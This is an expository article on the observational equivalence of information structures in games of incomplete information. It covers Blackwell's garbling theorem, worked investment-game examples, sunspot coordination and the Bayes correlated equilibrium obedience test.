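# Observational equivalence of information structures in games

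## What are information structures and equilibrium outcomes?

In a game of incomplete information, several players each choose an action, and each player's payoff depends on everyone's actions and on a fact that the players only partly know. Firms play such a game when they set their output before learning how strong demand will be, as do bidders for an oil field whose reserves nobody has measured. In the standard form of these games, which John Harsanyi introduced in three papers of 1967 and 1968, each player holds some private information, revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, and acts on the result.

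An outsider who studies such a game usually sees what the players did, and sometimes how the uncertain fact turned out, but it is much harder to see what the players knew when they acted. Quite different arrangements of private information can lead to the same actions with the same probabilities, and then no amount of data on play can distinguish them. Economists call such arrangements observationally equivalent.

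### The base game and the information structure

The uncertain fact is the *state*, written θ. The *base game* consists of the players, their available actions, and a payoff uᵢ(a, θ) for each player i, where the action profile a lists one action for every player. It doesn't specify what each player knows. *Identification of Information Structures in Bayesian Games* (Miyashita, 2024) uses a market as its running example. Each firm produces x units at a cost of x²/2 and sells them at a net price of (1 − τ)(θ − y), where y is total output, θ is an unknown level of demand and τ is a tax rate. This base game is complete without specifying whether the firms have done their own market research, have all read the same trade forecast, or know only the distribution of demand.

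An *information structure* describes what players learn before they act. It consists of a set of possible signals for each player and a joint probability distribution π(s, θ), where s is a signal profile, with one signal per player. Summing π(s, θ) over all signal profiles gives the *common prior*, the probability that all players assign to θ before they receive their signals. The distribution π also determines how accurate each signal is and how closely different players' signals are related. This relationship matters in a game because, for example, a firm that knows its rivals have read the same forecast can guess what they will produce. Every player knows the base game and π, but sees only her own signal.

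The prior can be part of either the base game or the information structure, and the resulting game is the same. *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) includes it in the base game. *Counterfactuals with Latent Information* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2022) includes it in the information structure, as above, which is convenient when an analyst has to infer the prior from data.

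The division of a game into a base game and an information structure is not new; Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, cite Gossner (2000) for an earlier use. Bergemann and Morris (2013), in *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information*, make the best case for it. Players' information may leave no trace that an analyst can observe, yet the outcome of a game can be very sensitive to it. Separating the two parts lets an analyst hold the base game fixed and ask what could happen across all possible information structures. She can also hold information fixed and change the base game, as when a government changes the tax.

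If players have private information about their own tastes or costs, those tastes or costs have to go into the state, and the players' knowledge of them into their signals. *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (2022) sets up its empirical framework this way. Its examples of information structures include complete information, each player knowing only her own component of the state, and no information.

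### Strategies, equilibrium and outcomes

A *strategy* for player i is a rule that turns her signal into an action, possibly with some randomness. The notation σᵢ(aᵢ | sᵢ) stands for the probability that she takes action aᵢ after signal sᵢ. Players randomise independently of one another once they have their signals, so the probability σ(a | s) of a whole action profile is the product of the individual probabilities. Player i's expected payoff is then

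Uᵢ(σ) = Σ uᵢ(a, θ) σ(a | s) π(s, θ), summed over all a, s and θ.

A *Bayes Nash equilibrium* is a strategy for every player such that no player can raise her expected payoff by switching to another strategy while the others keep to theirs. When a player receives a signal sᵢ, the action her strategy prescribes is at least as good as any alternative, given what sᵢ implies about the state and the others' signals, and hence about their likely actions. A game may have several equilibria, so one information structure can be consistent with several patterns of play.

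The *outcome* of an equilibrium is the joint probability distribution of action profiles and states that it generates:

φ(a, θ) = Σₛ σ(a | s) π(s, θ).

The formula multiplies the probability that signal profile s occurs together with θ by the probability that players with those signals choose a, then sums over all s. The sum removes the signals, so the outcome φ gives only how often each combination of actions occurs in each state. This is still enough to compute every player's expected payoff, because substituting φ into the payoff formula gives Uᵢ = Σ uᵢ(a, θ) φ(a, θ).

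### A signal that is right three times in four

The smallest example has one player, called a decision maker. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) uses two equally likely states, θ₁ and θ₂, and two actions, a₁ and a₂. The payoff is 1 if the action matches the state and 0 otherwise. The decision maker sees a signal, s₁ or s₂, that matches the state with probability q, here set to 3/4.

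After s₁, Bayes' rule gives θ₁ a probability of (1/2 × 3/4) / (1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 3/4. This revised probability is the decision maker's *posterior belief*. Choosing a₁ now pays 3/4 on average and choosing a₂ pays 1/4, so she follows the signal, and by symmetry she also follows s₂. With one player, that is all a Bayes Nash equilibrium amounts to. The outcome is:

| | θ₁ | θ₂ | Action distribution |
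|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| a₂ | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/2 |

Her expected payoff is the sum of the two matching cells, 3/4. Without a signal, the most she could expect is 1/2, so the signal raises her expected payoff by 1/4.

Suppose she sees two independent draws of the same signal. They agree with probability 5/8, and her posterior belief in the state they point to then rises to 9/10. If they disagree, it falls back to 1/2. Her expected payoff is 5/8 × 9/10 + 3/8 × 1/2, which is still 3/4. She learns something from the second draw, but in this problem it does not raise her expected payoff, because it never gives her a strict reason to act against the first. If she follows the first draw whenever the two disagree, the outcome is exactly the one in the table above.

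The two cases differ once we add a third, safe action that pays 0.8 in either state. With one draw she always takes the safe action and earns 0.8, since following the signal pays only 0.75 on average. With two draws she follows them when they agree and takes the safe action when they do not, which gives her an average of 5/8 × 0.9 + 3/8 × 0.8 = 0.8625. So a signal that seems useless in one decision problem may be valuable in another.

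### Garbling and Blackwell's ranking

There is nonetheless a sense in which two draws are better than one whatever the problem. Someone who has both draws can forget one of them, while someone with a single draw cannot produce another. Forgetting is a special case of *garbling*: a garbling of a signal is a random transformation of it that uses no further information about the state. If the original signal takes the value s with probability p(s | θ), its garbling takes the value t with probability

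r(t | θ) = Σₛ g(t | s) p(s | θ),

where g(t | s), the chance of turning s into t, is the same in every state.

The QuantEcon lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives another example of garbling. A signal takes the values high, middle and low with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in one state, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in the other. If a fair coin toss replaces each middle signal with high or low, high occurs with probability 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75 in the first state and 0.25 in the second, so the garbled signal identifies the state correctly three times in four. Further garbling cannot recover the original signal. If the states are equally likely, the original high signal produces a posterior probability of 6/7 for the first state, while the garbled signal produces only 3/4 or 1/4, and further garbling averages these beliefs, so it cannot produce 6/7.

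By a theorem of the statistician David Blackwell, one signal is at least as valuable as another to a single decision maker in every decision problem if and only if the other is a garbling of it. Blackwell (1951), *Comparison of Experiments*, took the idea of comparing signals across all problems from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. It proved that a garbling is never more useful than the original signal, and proved the converse for two states only. Sherman and Stein then proved the converse for finitely many signal values, and Blackwell (1953), *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without that restriction.

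One half of the theorem is easy. A decision maker with the better signal can garble it herself and follow whatever rule she would have used with the worse signal, so she does at least as well. The other half uses a geometric argument, which Wang (2026), in *Complementary Information Sources*, describes in terms of feasible behaviour. With each signal, a decision maker can achieve a set of state-by-state action probabilities, and this set is convex because she can randomise between rules. Take a decision problem with one action for each value of the worse signal, and consider the behaviour of always choosing the action that matches that signal. If the worse signal is not a garbling of the better one, this behaviour lies outside the better signal's set, so a plane separates it from the set. The plane has one coefficient for each pair of action and state, and using these coefficients as payoffs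 gives a problem in which the supposedly worse signal does strictly better.

Many pairs of signals cannot be ranked. With three states, for example, one signal might reveal only whether the state is the first, and another only whether it is the third. Someone paid for recognising the first state prefers the first signal, and someone paid for recognising the third state prefers the second signal, so neither signal is a garbling of the other.

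Two signals are equally useful in every decision problem exactly when they give the same distribution of posterior beliefs. Wang states the result in this form, and it goes back to Blackwell, who replaced every signal by a standard version whose only content is the belief it induces. Signals affect a decision maker's choice only through her beliefs. Each posterior belief has a best achievable payoff, and the value of a signal is the average of those payoffs over the beliefs it may produce, so signals with the same distribution of beliefs have the same value. Conversely, if the averages agree for every decision problem, the distributions must agree. For example, reporting two draws in order gives four possible values, while reporting only how many came up s₁ gives three. The two reports are equally useful because both give beliefs in θ₁ of 9/10, 1/2 and 1/10 with probabilities 5/16, 6/16 and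 5/16. Green and Stokey (1978), in *Two Representations of Information Structures and Their Comparisons*, note that the ranking of signals is the same under any prior that gives every state positive probability.

The comparison so far applies to a person with only one signal. Suppose instead that she already has a draw that is right three times in four, and can add either a copy of it or a fresh independent draw. Taken alone, the copy and the fresh draw have the same distribution of posterior beliefs, so Blackwell's theorem ranks them equally. But if she has the safe action available, the copy does not change her payoff, while the fresh draw raises it from 0.8 to 0.8625. *Comparisons of Signals* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica 2024) shows that signal A is more valuable than signal B, whatever other signals a person may have, only if every value of A either reveals the state or determines the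 value of B, which is a much stronger condition than B being a garbling of A.

In games, the outcome also depends on how the players' signals are related. Suppose two players each face the original matching problem and neither affects the other's payoff. They always act alike if they see the same draw of the signal, but only five times in eight if they see independent draws, even though each player's own signal is equally informative in both cases.

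### What an observer sees

An observer with data on both actions and states can estimate the whole outcome φ. An observer who sees only actions can estimate the *action distribution*, which is φ summed over states, like the last column of the table. In the one-player example, both entries in that column are one half, and they would be the same if the signal were right 60 per cent of the time or always. An observer who also had data on states could distinguish these cases. The symmetry of the example exaggerates how much information is lost without data on states. If the prior on θ₁ were 0.6, a decision maker with the same signal would choose a₁ with probability 0.55, and one with a perfect signal would choose it with probability 0.6, so an observer who knew the prior could learn something about the signal from actions alone.

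Real data often lie somewhere between the two. Bergemann and colleagues consider a worker whose potential earnings are recorded only if he takes a job, and auctions in which only the winning bid is public. When players care about one another's actions, even complete data on actions and states can leave it unclear what each player knows. In Miyashita's example, an agent whose action follows the state closely may have an accurate signal, or she may have good reason to move with better-informed agents.

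Two information structures are *observationally equivalent in a game* if that base game has an equilibrium under each that produces the same outcome. One draw and two draws are equivalent in the matching problem, but not once the safe action is available. Similarly, in Miyashita's tax example, two information structures that produce the same market outcome at one tax rate may no longer do so after the rate changes. Two structures are *equivalent in every game*, a much stronger relation, if they have the same set of equilibrium outcomes whatever the base game. For a single decision maker, Blackwell's theorem characterizes when this holds. With several players, it also depends on beliefs about other players' beliefs.

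An analyst with data on play has to ask which information structures could have produced the data. Bergemann and Morris approach this set through what they call Bayes correlated equilibrium. To predict play under a new tax, she also has to know which of those structures would still lead to the same play after the change. If she would rather work with a simple structure than the true one, she needs to know when the substitution would not change her conclusions.

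## How can different signals lead to the same play?

A game in which two players each decide whether to invest is enough to show how this happens. The state is good or bad with equal probability. Investing pays 1 in the good state and −1 in the bad one, plus 0.1 if the other player invests and minus 0.1 if she does not. Not investing pays 0. The game closely resembles one in Bergemann and Morris, where two firms consider a project and each firm's payoff depends slightly on whether the other takes part.

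Suppose a player believes that the state is good with probability p and that the other player invests with probability q. Investing then gives her an expected payoff of

(2p − 1) + 0.1 × (2q − 1).

The second term always lies between −0.1 and 0.1. She therefore invests if p is above 0.55, regardless of what she expects the other player to do, and never invests if p is below 0.45. Her choice can depend on the other player's only when p is between these two values.

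### Four information structures, one action distribution

The four information structures compared next all have a public signal, meaning that both players see the same signal and know that they do.

- A: a signal that matches the state with probability 3/4.
- B: half the time, a signal that reveals the state. The other half, the players see only the toss of a fair coin, which has nothing to do with the state.
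- C: a signal that always reveals the state.
- D: only the coin toss.

In A, the players believe that the state is good with probability 3/4 after a good signal and 1/4 after a bad one. Both beliefs lie outside the middle range, so in the only equilibrium, both players invest after a good signal and neither does after a bad one. The same argument applies to C, where the beliefs are 1 and 0.

In D, the players learn nothing about the state, so p stays at 1/2 and the first term of the formula disappears. Investing pays 0.1 if the other player invests and −0.1 if she does not, so each player wants to match the other. It is an equilibrium for both to invest on heads and not on tails, because a player who deviated would lose 0.1. B combines the two cases. Its four signals (good, bad, heads and tails) each occur a quarter of the time, and in one equilibrium both players invest after good and after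 heads.

| | Both invest, good state | Both invest, bad state | Both invest, overall | Expected payoff per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.3 |
| B | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.3 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.55 |
| D | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.05 |

In these equilibria, an observer who sees only actions finds both players investing half the time and neither investing otherwise, under all four structures. If she also sees the state, she can identify C and D, but she still cannot tell A from B, however long she watches, because the two have the same outcome.

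### Several signals lead to one action

In B, the players invest after the signal good, which makes them certain that the state is good, and after heads, which gives them no information about it. The two signals are equally likely, so the state is good in (1 + 1/2)/2 = 3/4 of the cases in which they invest. Players in A assign the same probability to the good state when they invest. Merging good with heads, and bad with tails, turns B into A, so A is a garbling of B in the terms of the previous section. The players' choices carry out this garbling because they act the same way after both signals in each merged pair.

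Signals that don't involve a coin can also lead to the same play. For example, a public signal could have four equally likely values, which lead to beliefs of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 that the state is good. The players invest after the first two values, when their average belief is again 3/4, and the outcome is the same as in A. Infinitely many other sets of beliefs would give the same outcome, because the data determine only the players' average belief when they take each action.

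The argument assumes that information is free or that players have it for some other purpose. *An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition* (2025) studies players who buy their signals for the game at hand. Paying to distinguish between two signals that lead to the same action is wasteful, so at the optimum each signal leads to a single action that no other signal leads to. Players who had to pay for every such distinction and would play only this game would have no reason to choose B over A, but they might well choose B if they thought the payoffs could change.

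### A shared coin can replace information

The players in C act together because they know the state, and those in D act together because they see the same coin. In D, a player who sees heads learns what the other player is about to do, which makes investing strictly better for her even though she learns nothing about the return on her investment.

This works only because the coin is shared. Bergemann and colleagues analyse a one-player version of A and B with the same probabilities, in which the player randomises for herself when she learns nothing about the state. If the two players here had no coin and each invested with probability 1/2 whenever they learned nothing, exactly one of them would invest a quarter of the time, and the observer could distinguish this from A. The observer could also detect coins that are only partly shared. If each player in D saw her own coin, and the two coins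 agreed with probability r, following her coin on heads would give her an expected payoff of 0.1 × (2r − 1). Following the coins would therefore remain an equilibrium as long as r was at least 1/2, but one player would invest alone in a share 1 − r of cases.

Economists call a random event that has no bearing on payoffs, but that players use to coordinate, a *sunspot*. *Sunspots in the Laboratory* (Duffy and Fisher, 2005) reported the first direct evidence that people coordinate this way. Sunspots always affected play in a call market with a closed order book, but only occasionally in a double auction, where traders could see some of one another's bids and offers. Participants also needed a common understanding of what the random announcement meant. *The Power of Sunspots* (Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer, 2017) varied the random signals in a coordination game and found that play followed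 them readily when they were public and salient. Highly correlated private signals sometimes had the same effect, even where following them was not an equilibrium. These experiments suggest that people can play equilibria like the one in D, but that they won't always do so when a coin is available.

It also matters whether one player's investing makes the other more or less willing to invest. Suppose investing paid 0.1 less if the other player invested and 0.1 more if she did not. A would still have one equilibrium, with the same outcome as before. But two players who both saw heads would no longer both want to invest, so B could not reproduce that outcome. A shared coin can still coordinate players in such a game by encouraging one to act and the other not to. Bergemann and colleagues give the example of two firms deciding whether to enter a market. Each firm's entry cost is equally likely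 to be 0 or 2, independently of the other's. Before costs, a firm earns 3 if it enters alone and 1 if both enter. In one equilibrium, a firm enters only if its cost is low. If a shared coin picks one firm at random, there is also an equilibrium in which low-cost firms always enter and a high-cost firm enters only when the coin picks it.

### Following the state through another player

So far, both players have had the same information. In another structure, player 1 receives the signals of B, but player 2 learns only whether player 1's signal is one of the two after which player 1 invests (good or heads). Player 2 can infer that the state is good with probability 3/4 if player 1 is going to invest and 1/4 if not, so she makes the same choice as player 1. When player 1 sees heads, she knows that player 2 will invest, so she invests too. The outcome is the same as in A and B. Player 2 has done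 no research on the state, but her choices match it three times in four, which to an observer would look like the result of moderately good research.

In *Observing Actions in Bayesian Games*, Grafenhofer and Kuhle (2019) study a model in which each member of a large population decides whether to attack a status quo, as depositors do in a bank run. The attack succeeds if the share of people attacking exceeds the strength of the status quo, θ. Each person receives one noisy signal about θ and another about the share attacking. (The second signal depends on what people do, so this goes beyond the information structures defined earlier.) If the error in the second signal is always smaller than 1/2, then for any threshold t between 0 and 1 there is an equilibrium in which everyone attacks when θ is below t and no one attacks otherwise. In this equilibrium, a person whose second signal is above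 1/2 knows that the attack will succeed, so she joins it. No one needs the signal about θ. Behaviour is the same whatever the quality of people's direct information about θ, so we cannot infer that quality from data on θ and the attacks.

Miyashita treats the same difficulty in games with quadratic payoffs and normally distributed signals.

### B has further equilibria and A has none

The comparison of A and B relied on a particular equilibrium of B. After heads, the players can both invest, both stay out, or each invest with probability 1/2, which leaves the other indifferent. They have the same three possibilities after tails, whatever they do after heads, so B has nine equilibria. If the players ignore the coin and always invest when they do not learn the state, both invest three-quarters of the time and each earns 0.325 on average. If they instead always stay out when they do not learn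 the state, both invest a quarter of the time and each earns 0.275. A has a single equilibrium, because neither of its signals leaves the players in the middle range of beliefs.

So B can produce A's outcome and several others, but A can produce only its own. The observer could reject A but not B if the data showed both players investing a quarter of the time, and could reject neither if they showed both investing half the time. She could also tell the two structures apart if she knew that players with no news about the state never invest, so whether A and B are indistinguishable depends on what she assumes about the choice of equilibrium.

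The extra equilibria come from what the players know about each other. Someone who sees heads is sure that the other player has seen heads, and this certainty lets both of them invest, or both stay out. Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar (2026), in *Similarity of Information in Games*, show that such beliefs can change the set of equilibria even when each player's own information about the state stays the same. In their example, two depositors each receive a good, middling or bad signal about a bank's health, and a depositor with the middling signal joins a run only if she thinks it likely enough that the other's signal is middling or bad. A higher correlation between the two signals can reduce the size of the largest run possible in equilibrium, because it can make a depositor with the middling signal think it more likely that the other has seen the good one. The set of equilibria depends on how likely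 each player thinks it is, given her own signal, that the other has seen the same thing.

Merging B's signals into A removes equilibria, but giving players less information can also add them. In *What it is to Obey*, Whitmeyer (2026) constructs coordination games in which players who learn only which action to take have an additional equilibrium. That equilibrium is worse for the designer of the signals, and richer signals would have ruled it out.

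### A charge for investing

Now suppose a government charges 1/4 for investing and the players' information does not change. The expected payoff from investing falls by 1/4 whatever the signal.

In A, a player who has seen the good signal expects 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.25 = 0.35 from investing alongside the other player, and 0.15 even if she invests alone. Both players therefore still invest after the good signal, which comes half the time, and each earns 0.35/2 = 0.175 on average. In B, a player who knows that the state is good earns 1 + 0.1 − 0.25 = 0.85. But heads and tails carry no news about the state, and investing after either now yields at most 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15, so neither player does. Both invest only a quarter of the time, and each earns 0.85/4 = 0.2125 on average.

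| | Both invest, no charge | Both invest, charge of 1/4 | Expected payoff, charge of 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.175 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.2125 |
| C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.425 |
| D | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

With the charge, each of the four structures has only one equilibrium, so these differences don't come from the choice between equilibria. An observer who sees only actions can now distinguish A from B and D, but not from C. Players in B invest less often than players in A but earn more, because they know which of their former investments were based only on the coin and can drop those. In the one-player version, which has no bonus for investing together, the same charge produces a wider payoff gap, 0.125 against 0.1875. The bonus narrows the gap here because players in A still collect the bonus twice as often as players in B.

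A and B already differed before the charge, but at the old payoffs the difference had no effect on what anyone did. A subsidy of 1/4 would also make play differ: players in A would still invest half the time, while those in B would invest whenever they did not know the state to be bad, which is three-quarters of the time. Small changes in payoffs may not reveal the difference. With a charge of 0.05, two players who see heads can still gain 0.05 each by investing together, and the equilibrium of B in which they follow the coin again has the same outcome as A. This holds up to a charge of 0.1. At a charge of 1/4, no choice of equilibrium makes the two structures equivalent. Predicting play after such a change without knowing which structure generated the data is a separate problem, and the first step is to describe every structure that fits the play of one fixed game.

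## Which information structures fit the same play in one fixed game?

An observer who records actions and states in one base game for long enough learns the outcome φ. She can then rule out every information structure except those under which the game has an equilibrium generating φ. The remaining structures form the *equivalence class* of φ, or its class for short. In the investment game of the previous section, the class of A's outcome contains A, B, and the structure in which player 2 learns only whether player 1 is about to invest. It excludes C and D, which have other outcomes.

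Each class corresponds to one outcome, so a structure with several equilibria can belong to several classes. In one equilibrium of B, the players invest whenever they do not learn the state, so they invest in every good state and half of the bad ones. A new public signal, E, produces the same outcome. It warns the players in half of the bad states and gives no warning otherwise. When there is no warning, their belief in the good state rises to 2/3, so in the only equilibrium they invest unless warned. B is therefore observationally equivalent to E through one of B's equilibria and to A through another. But A and E have one equilibrium each, with different outcomes, so no data could fit both.

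A stronger relation would require two structures to have the same set of equilibrium outcomes in the game. A and B fail this requirement because B has equilibria that A lacks, and the two kinds of signal in Whitmeyer's coordination games also fail it. For an observer with data from a single equilibrium, the weaker relation is the relevant one, since her data don't include play from any other equilibrium.

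An observer who sees only actions is left with a larger set, consisting of every structure in the class of any outcome that has the action distribution she sees. That is why A, B, C and D all fitted the same data on actions.

### The obedience test

Some outcomes cannot arise under any information structure. For example, no information could lead both players to invest only in the bad state, because each would lose 0.9 whenever she invested. To check whether some structure produces an outcome, we can suppose that each player knows only the action she is about to take, which is the least she can know, and ask whether she would be willing to take it.

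Let μ be the prior, and write a₋ᵢ for the actions of everyone except player i. An outcome φ is a *Bayes correlated equilibrium* if it meets two conditions. It has to respect the prior, so that for every state θ

Σ φ(a, θ) = μ(θ), summed over all action profiles a.

It also has to satisfy *obedience*. For every player i, every action aᵢ and every alternative bᵢ,

Σ [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ)] φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) ≥ 0, summed over a₋ᵢ and θ.

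Suppose a mediator draws a and θ from φ and privately recommends aᵢ to player i. The left-hand side is then player i's expected gain from following this recommendation instead of switching to bᵢ, multiplied by the probability that she receives it. Multiplying by a positive number doesn't change the sign, and it keeps the condition linear in φ.

A's outcome passes the test. Both players invest in the good state with probability 3/8 and in the bad state with probability 1/8. A player who receives the recommendation to invest knows that the other player has received it too, so investing pays 1.1 in the good state and −0.9 in the bad one, and not investing pays 0. Her gain from obeying is

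3/8 × 1.1 − 1/8 × 0.9 = 0.4125 − 0.1125 = 0.30.

If the recommendation is not to invest, the other player will stay out. Investing anyway would yield 0.9 in the good state, which now has probability 1/8, and −1.1 in the bad state, which has probability 3/8. That comes to −0.30, so she again gains 0.30 by obeying.

More generally, let both players receive the same recommendation, and let it match the state with probability q. The gain from obeying a recommendation to invest is

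(q/2) × 1.1 − ((1 − q)/2) × 0.9 = q − 0.45,

and by symmetry the gain from obeying a recommendation not to invest is the same. The outcome is a Bayes correlated equilibrium exactly when q is at least 0.45. So players may follow a common recommendation that is wrong slightly more often than it is right, because acting together is worth 0.1 to them.

If the mediator instead draws the players' recommendations independently given the state, the players can no longer count on acting together. The gain from obeying becomes (2q − 1)(1 + 0.1(2q − 1))/2, which is negative for any q below 1/2. At q = 3/4 it is 0.2625 instead of 0.30. An observer could easily tell the two cases apart, since with independent recommendations one player invests alone 3/8 of the time.

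### Why the test is exact

Bergemann and Morris proved that an outcome φ can arise in a Bayes Nash equilibrium under some information structure if and only if φ is a Bayes correlated equilibrium. The class of φ is therefore non-empty exactly when φ is a Bayes correlated equilibrium.

Suppose an equilibrium σ under an information structure π generates φ. Every signal profile leads to some action profile, so summing φ(a, θ) over all a gives the total probability of θ under π, which is μ(θ). The first condition therefore holds.

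For obedience, take a player i and a signal sᵢ after which she chooses aᵢ with positive probability. Since σ is an equilibrium, aᵢ must be at least as good for her as any bᵢ, given sᵢ:

Σ [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ)] σ₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s₋ᵢ) π(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ, θ) ≥ 0, summed over a₋ᵢ, s₋ᵢ and θ.

Here σ₋ᵢ is the product of the other players' strategies, and we have again multiplied the expected gain by the probability of the signal. We then multiply both sides by σᵢ(aᵢ | sᵢ). For signals after which she never chooses aᵢ, this gives 0 ≥ 0, so the inequality holds for all her signals and we can sum it over sᵢ. The payoff difference in brackets does not depend on the signals, so its coefficient is the sum of σ(a | s) π(s, θ) over all signal profiles, which is φ(a, θ) by the definition of an outcome. The result is the obedience inequality.

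In B, players gain 1.1 by investing after the signal good and 0.1 by investing after heads. Each signal comes a quarter of the time, so the total gain is 0.275 + 0.025 = 0.30, which matches the gain from obeying in A. A player who would want to invest after either signal still wants to invest if she knows only that one of the two has occurred.

For the other half, suppose an outcome φ meets both conditions. The direct information structure generates it. In this structure, each player's signals are her own actions, read as recommendations, and the joint distribution of signals and the state is φ. This structure has the right prior because φ respects the prior. Suppose everyone except player i follows their recommendations. When player i receives the recommendation aᵢ, she assigns each pair (a₋ᵢ, θ) the probability φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) divided by the total probability of aᵢ. Dividing the obedience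 inequality by the same total shows that no other action does better than aᵢ. Following the recommendations is therefore an equilibrium, and its outcome is φ.

With infinitely many possible signals, the sums over signals become integrals, which Bergemann and colleagues describe as a routine extension. They also use a version without the first condition, for an analyst who does not know the prior. In that version, an outcome can arise under some information structure with some prior exactly when it satisfies obedience. The construction guarantees only that obeying is one equilibrium of the direct structure. The next section discusses when that is enough, which depends on what the modeller wants to conclude.

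### From correlated equilibrium to incomplete information

The argument goes back to Robert Aumann, who in 1974 introduced *correlated equilibrium* for games without an uncertain state. In a correlated equilibrium, players observe related random events before they act. In the game of chicken, for example, each player gets 6 if both are cautious and 0 if both are bold. If only one is bold, the bold player gets 7 and the cautious one gets 2. Without signals, the game has three equilibria, and the symmetric one gives each player 14/3. Now let a mediator choose with equal probability between (cautious, cautious), (bold, cautious) and (cautious, bold), and tell each player only her own action. A player told to be cautious thinks the other is equally likely to be cautious or bold, so she expects (6 + 2)/2 = 4 from obeying and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 from being bold. A player told to be bold knows that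 the other is cautious, and prefers 7 to 6. Both therefore obey, and each gets 5 on average, which no mixture of the three equilibria can give to both players.

The 1974 definition of correlated equilibrium allows a player to know more than her recommended action. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann 1987) gives a simpler definition, in which she knows only that action, and shows that the two definitions produce the same distributions of actions when the players' information can vary freely. This is the result above for a game with only one possible state. The paper's main theorem concerns a model in which the players share a prior over everything they may be uncertain about, including one another's choices. If each player maximises her expected payoff given what she knows, the distribution of actions must be a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated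 equilibrium can arise in this way. The model is written from the viewpoint of an outside observer, who is as uncertain about the players' choices as about any other fact.

The obedience test depends on the players sharing a common prior. Aumann also considered players with different priors, and found that almost anything can then happen. In one zero-sum game, different priors allow both players to expect a gain of 3. If the players may not share a prior, the obedience test can reject behaviour that reasonable players could produce.

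Extending correlated equilibrium to games with an uncertain state raised the question of how much the mediator may know. In *Five legitimate definitions of correlated equilibrium in games with incomplete information*, Forges (1993) compared four definitions from the literature with an approach based on players' full hierarchies of beliefs. She found that the four differ if the model fixes the players' private information in advance, but not otherwise. A mistake in that paper led her to re-examine the definitions in *Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information Revisited* (2006).

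Bergemann and Morris explain that the earlier literature generally assumed a mediator could pass on only what the players jointly knew already. If the players in the investment game start out knowing nothing, such a mediator can toss coins for them, as in D, but can't produce the outcomes of A or C. Bayes correlated equilibrium drops this restriction, so a recommendation can depend on the state in ways that no player could have worked out. An outside observer needs this broader concept because she doesn't know what the players knew to begin with.

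### The least a player can know

Replacing each player's signal with the action it leads to turns any member of a class into the direct structure. The formula for an outcome, φ(a, θ) = Σₛ σ(a | s) π(s, θ), has the same form as the formula for a garbling, with the strategies as the random transformation. Since σ is a product of individual strategies, each player can carry out her part alone, using only her own signal and her own randomisation. In this sense the direct structure is the least informative member of the class. Miyashita makes the corresponding observation for games with quadratic payoffs, where a one-dimensional signal that acts as a recommendation holds the minimum information a player needs to behave as she does.

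This gives the observer a lower bound on what each player knows. If the outcome is A's, each player's signal must be at least as informative about the state as one that is right three times in four. The bound holds however a player got her information, even if she only learned what the other player was about to do.

The players must be able to garble their signals separately. C reveals the state to both players, but they cannot turn it into A, because they would both have to make the same mistake a quarter of the time, and players who add noise separately will not always make the same mistakes. They could do it if they had a shared random number in addition to C. Even then the structure would not belong to the class of A's outcome, because a player who knew that the state was bad would refuse to make the mistake.

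### The most a player can know

Any structure in the class amounts to the direct structure plus some extra signals, because we can add to each player's signal the action that her strategy picks and treat the rest as extra. The extra signals can be of any kind, as long as every player still finds her recommended action optimal after every signal she might receive. Incentives therefore set an upper limit on the players' information.

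In an example in Milchtaich (2013), *Implementability of Correlated and Communication Equilibrium Outcomes in Incomplete Information Games*, extra information makes a player unwilling to follow a recommendation. Each of two players has one of two equally likely types. A player's message recommends a particular action with probability 3/4 if the other player is of one type and 1/2 if she is of the other. After that recommendation, the probability he assigns to the first type rises from 1/2 to 0.6, and he is still willing to follow it. In a variation, the message also includes the action he would have been recommended if his own type had been different, drawn independently. If both recommendations are for that action, the probability rises to almost 0.7, which makes a different action better for one of his types.

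In the investment game we can find the upper limit exactly. With A's outcome, the two players always act alike, so each knows what the other will do. By the payoff formula of the previous section, a player is then willing to invest if her belief in the good state is at least 0.45, and to stay out if it is at most 0.55. The state is good in 3/4 of the cases where she invests, so her beliefs in those cases must average 3/4. Within these limits, her signal is most informative when her beliefs are as far apart as possible, so when she invests, her belief is either 1 or 0.45. For the average to be 3/4, it must be 1 in 6/11 of these cases. When she stays out, her belief is 0 in 6/11 of cases and 0.55 in the rest.

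A public signal with these four beliefs generates A's outcome, so the limit is attainable for both players at once. The signal goes further than B, in which the players who do not learn the state have a belief of 1/2. Oddly, both players invest when the good state has probability 0.45 and both stay out when it has probability 0.55, because each expects the other to do the same.

The data cannot identify a player's information, but in this game they put narrow bounds on how much it would help her in a separate bet on the state. She would guess right 75 per cent of the time with the least information compatible with A's outcome, and about 80 per cent of the time with the most. The second figure combines the times she was certain, when she would always be right, with the rest, when she would be right 55 per cent of the time.

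### Mixtures of members

A publicly announced mixture of two information structures in the same class is also in that class. Suppose a random draw, independent of the state, selects one of the two structures, and everyone learns the result. The players can then play the equilibrium that generates φ under the selected structure. No one gains by deviating, and the mixture generates φ because both equilibria do.

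Applying the same construction to structures from different classes gives an average of their outcomes. For example, B is C half the time and D half the time, and the players know which. The construction also shows why the set of Bayes correlated equilibria of a game is convex, meaning that any average of two of them is also one.

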